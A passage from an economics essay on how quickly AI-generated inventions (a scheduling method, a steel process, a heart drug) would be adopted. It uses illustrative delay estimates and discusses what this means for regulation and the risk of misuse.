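One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that the last 10% of knowledge work probably includes the critical bottlenecks, so employers might hire more people to do it. This is the weak-link argument applied to jobs. It matters less for advanced AI than for AI that barely meets Alexander's 90% threshold.

Alexander also expects AI to surpass the best human experts in most fields about four years after it reaches his threshold. If both his median estimates are right, people would still be deciding where to use the first generation of capable AI when a much better one arrived. A firm that had spent five years preparing for the first generation might have to start again, or it might find that the newer system made most of that preparation unnecessary.

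The three forecasts are hard to compare because Cowen estimates economic growth, Amodei the pace of medical research, and Alexander the share of jobs that AI does. Cowen expects people to remain in charge of most of the slow sectors, which would keep s small. Alexander expects AI to do much of the adopting, which would leave regulation as the main delay. No evidence yet shows who is right about s, because the AI in the software studies still needed people to direct it.

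### Three inventions compared

Suppose AI invents a better way to schedule deliveries, a cheaper way to make steel and a drug for heart failure. The table divides the time each would take to reach half of its potential users. The years are again invented, and each delay starts when the previous one ends.

| | Scheduling method | Steel process | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-bound delay | 6 years | 8 years | 7 years |
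| Physical delay | none | 12 years | 8 years |
| Institutional delay | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Total with human adopters | 7 years | 22 years | 20 years |
| Human part 100 times faster | about 1 year | about 14 years | about 13 years |
| Physical part faster too | about 1 year | about 5 years | about 9 years |

In the last row, the physical part becomes four times faster for the steel process but only twice as fast for the drug, because a trial has to follow patients long enough for the disease to respond.

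Almost all of the delay in adopting the scheduling method comes from people. Firms have to hear about it, test it against last year's orders and retrain their planners. AI managers could do all of this in days, but changing contracts with drivers and customers would still take a year.

The average would change less than this suggests while AI-run firms were few. Suppose they have 30% of the market and adopt the method at once. For the method to reach half of the market, firms with human managers must adopt it in another 20%, which is two sevenths of their business. If adoption among those firms follows an S-curve that reaches half after 7 years and takes 6 years to climb from 10% to 90%, the method reaches half of the market after almost 6 years instead of 7. Once AI-run firms have more than half of the market, the lag falls to about a year. How soon that happens depends on how fast new firms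 can take customers from old ones.

Existing steelworks cause most of the delay in adopting the new steel process. By Salter's rule, owners will keep them if the new process saves only a little, so AI managers might do no better than 14 years. If it saves enough to make the old plants unprofitable, the 12 years could shrink to the time it takes to build enough new plants.

The table may overstate how much AI would shorten the lag for the heart drug. If regulators want to know how many patients survive for five years, the trial must last at least five years, although another measure, such as a blood test, might predict survival sooner. Suppose also that 3 of the 7 human-bound years come from doctors' caution about prescribing the drug, and that the law still requires a doctor to prescribe it. AI could answer doctors' questions but couldn't make the decision for them, so those 3 years would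 remain and the total lag would be about 12 years instead of 9.

### Time left for deciding what comes first

On these figures, the scheduling method would be in wide use about a year after its invention. The first AI-run firms might use it within days. If a legislature took two years to pass a law about such methods, most firms would already be using them. Governments that wanted to influence how the method was used would need rules in place before its invention, such as a list of uses that require prior permission.

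For the steel process, a lag of about five years would remain. Steelworks are hard to hide, and their builders usually need permits, so a government could see the change coming and decide where to allow it first. For the drug, the remaining lag would be about nine years, and nobody could lawfully sell it for most of that time. Much of this wait is time spent deciding whether to allow the drug, so a government that shortened the review to get it sooner would also have less time to change its mind.

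These estimates consider each invention separately, so they leave out the queues that may form if AI makes inventions much more common. Suppose a drug agency can assess 50 treatments a year and AI-run laboratories submit 500. After three years, 1,350 would be waiting, and the agency would need another 27 years to assess them at the same pace. AI could help the agency read applications faster, but the trials would still compete for the same patients. The agency would have to decide which treatments to assess first, and one for a common disease might reach patients within a few years while one for a rare disease waited for decades.

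Harmful uses of AI may not face these delays. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. He gives the example of a criminal who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. Such an attack could come in the same year as the method behind it, long before the heart drug reached its first patient outside a trial. A government with only a year to act might therefore give new security methods to banks and hospitals first, and release them to everyone else once those institutions had repaired their systems.
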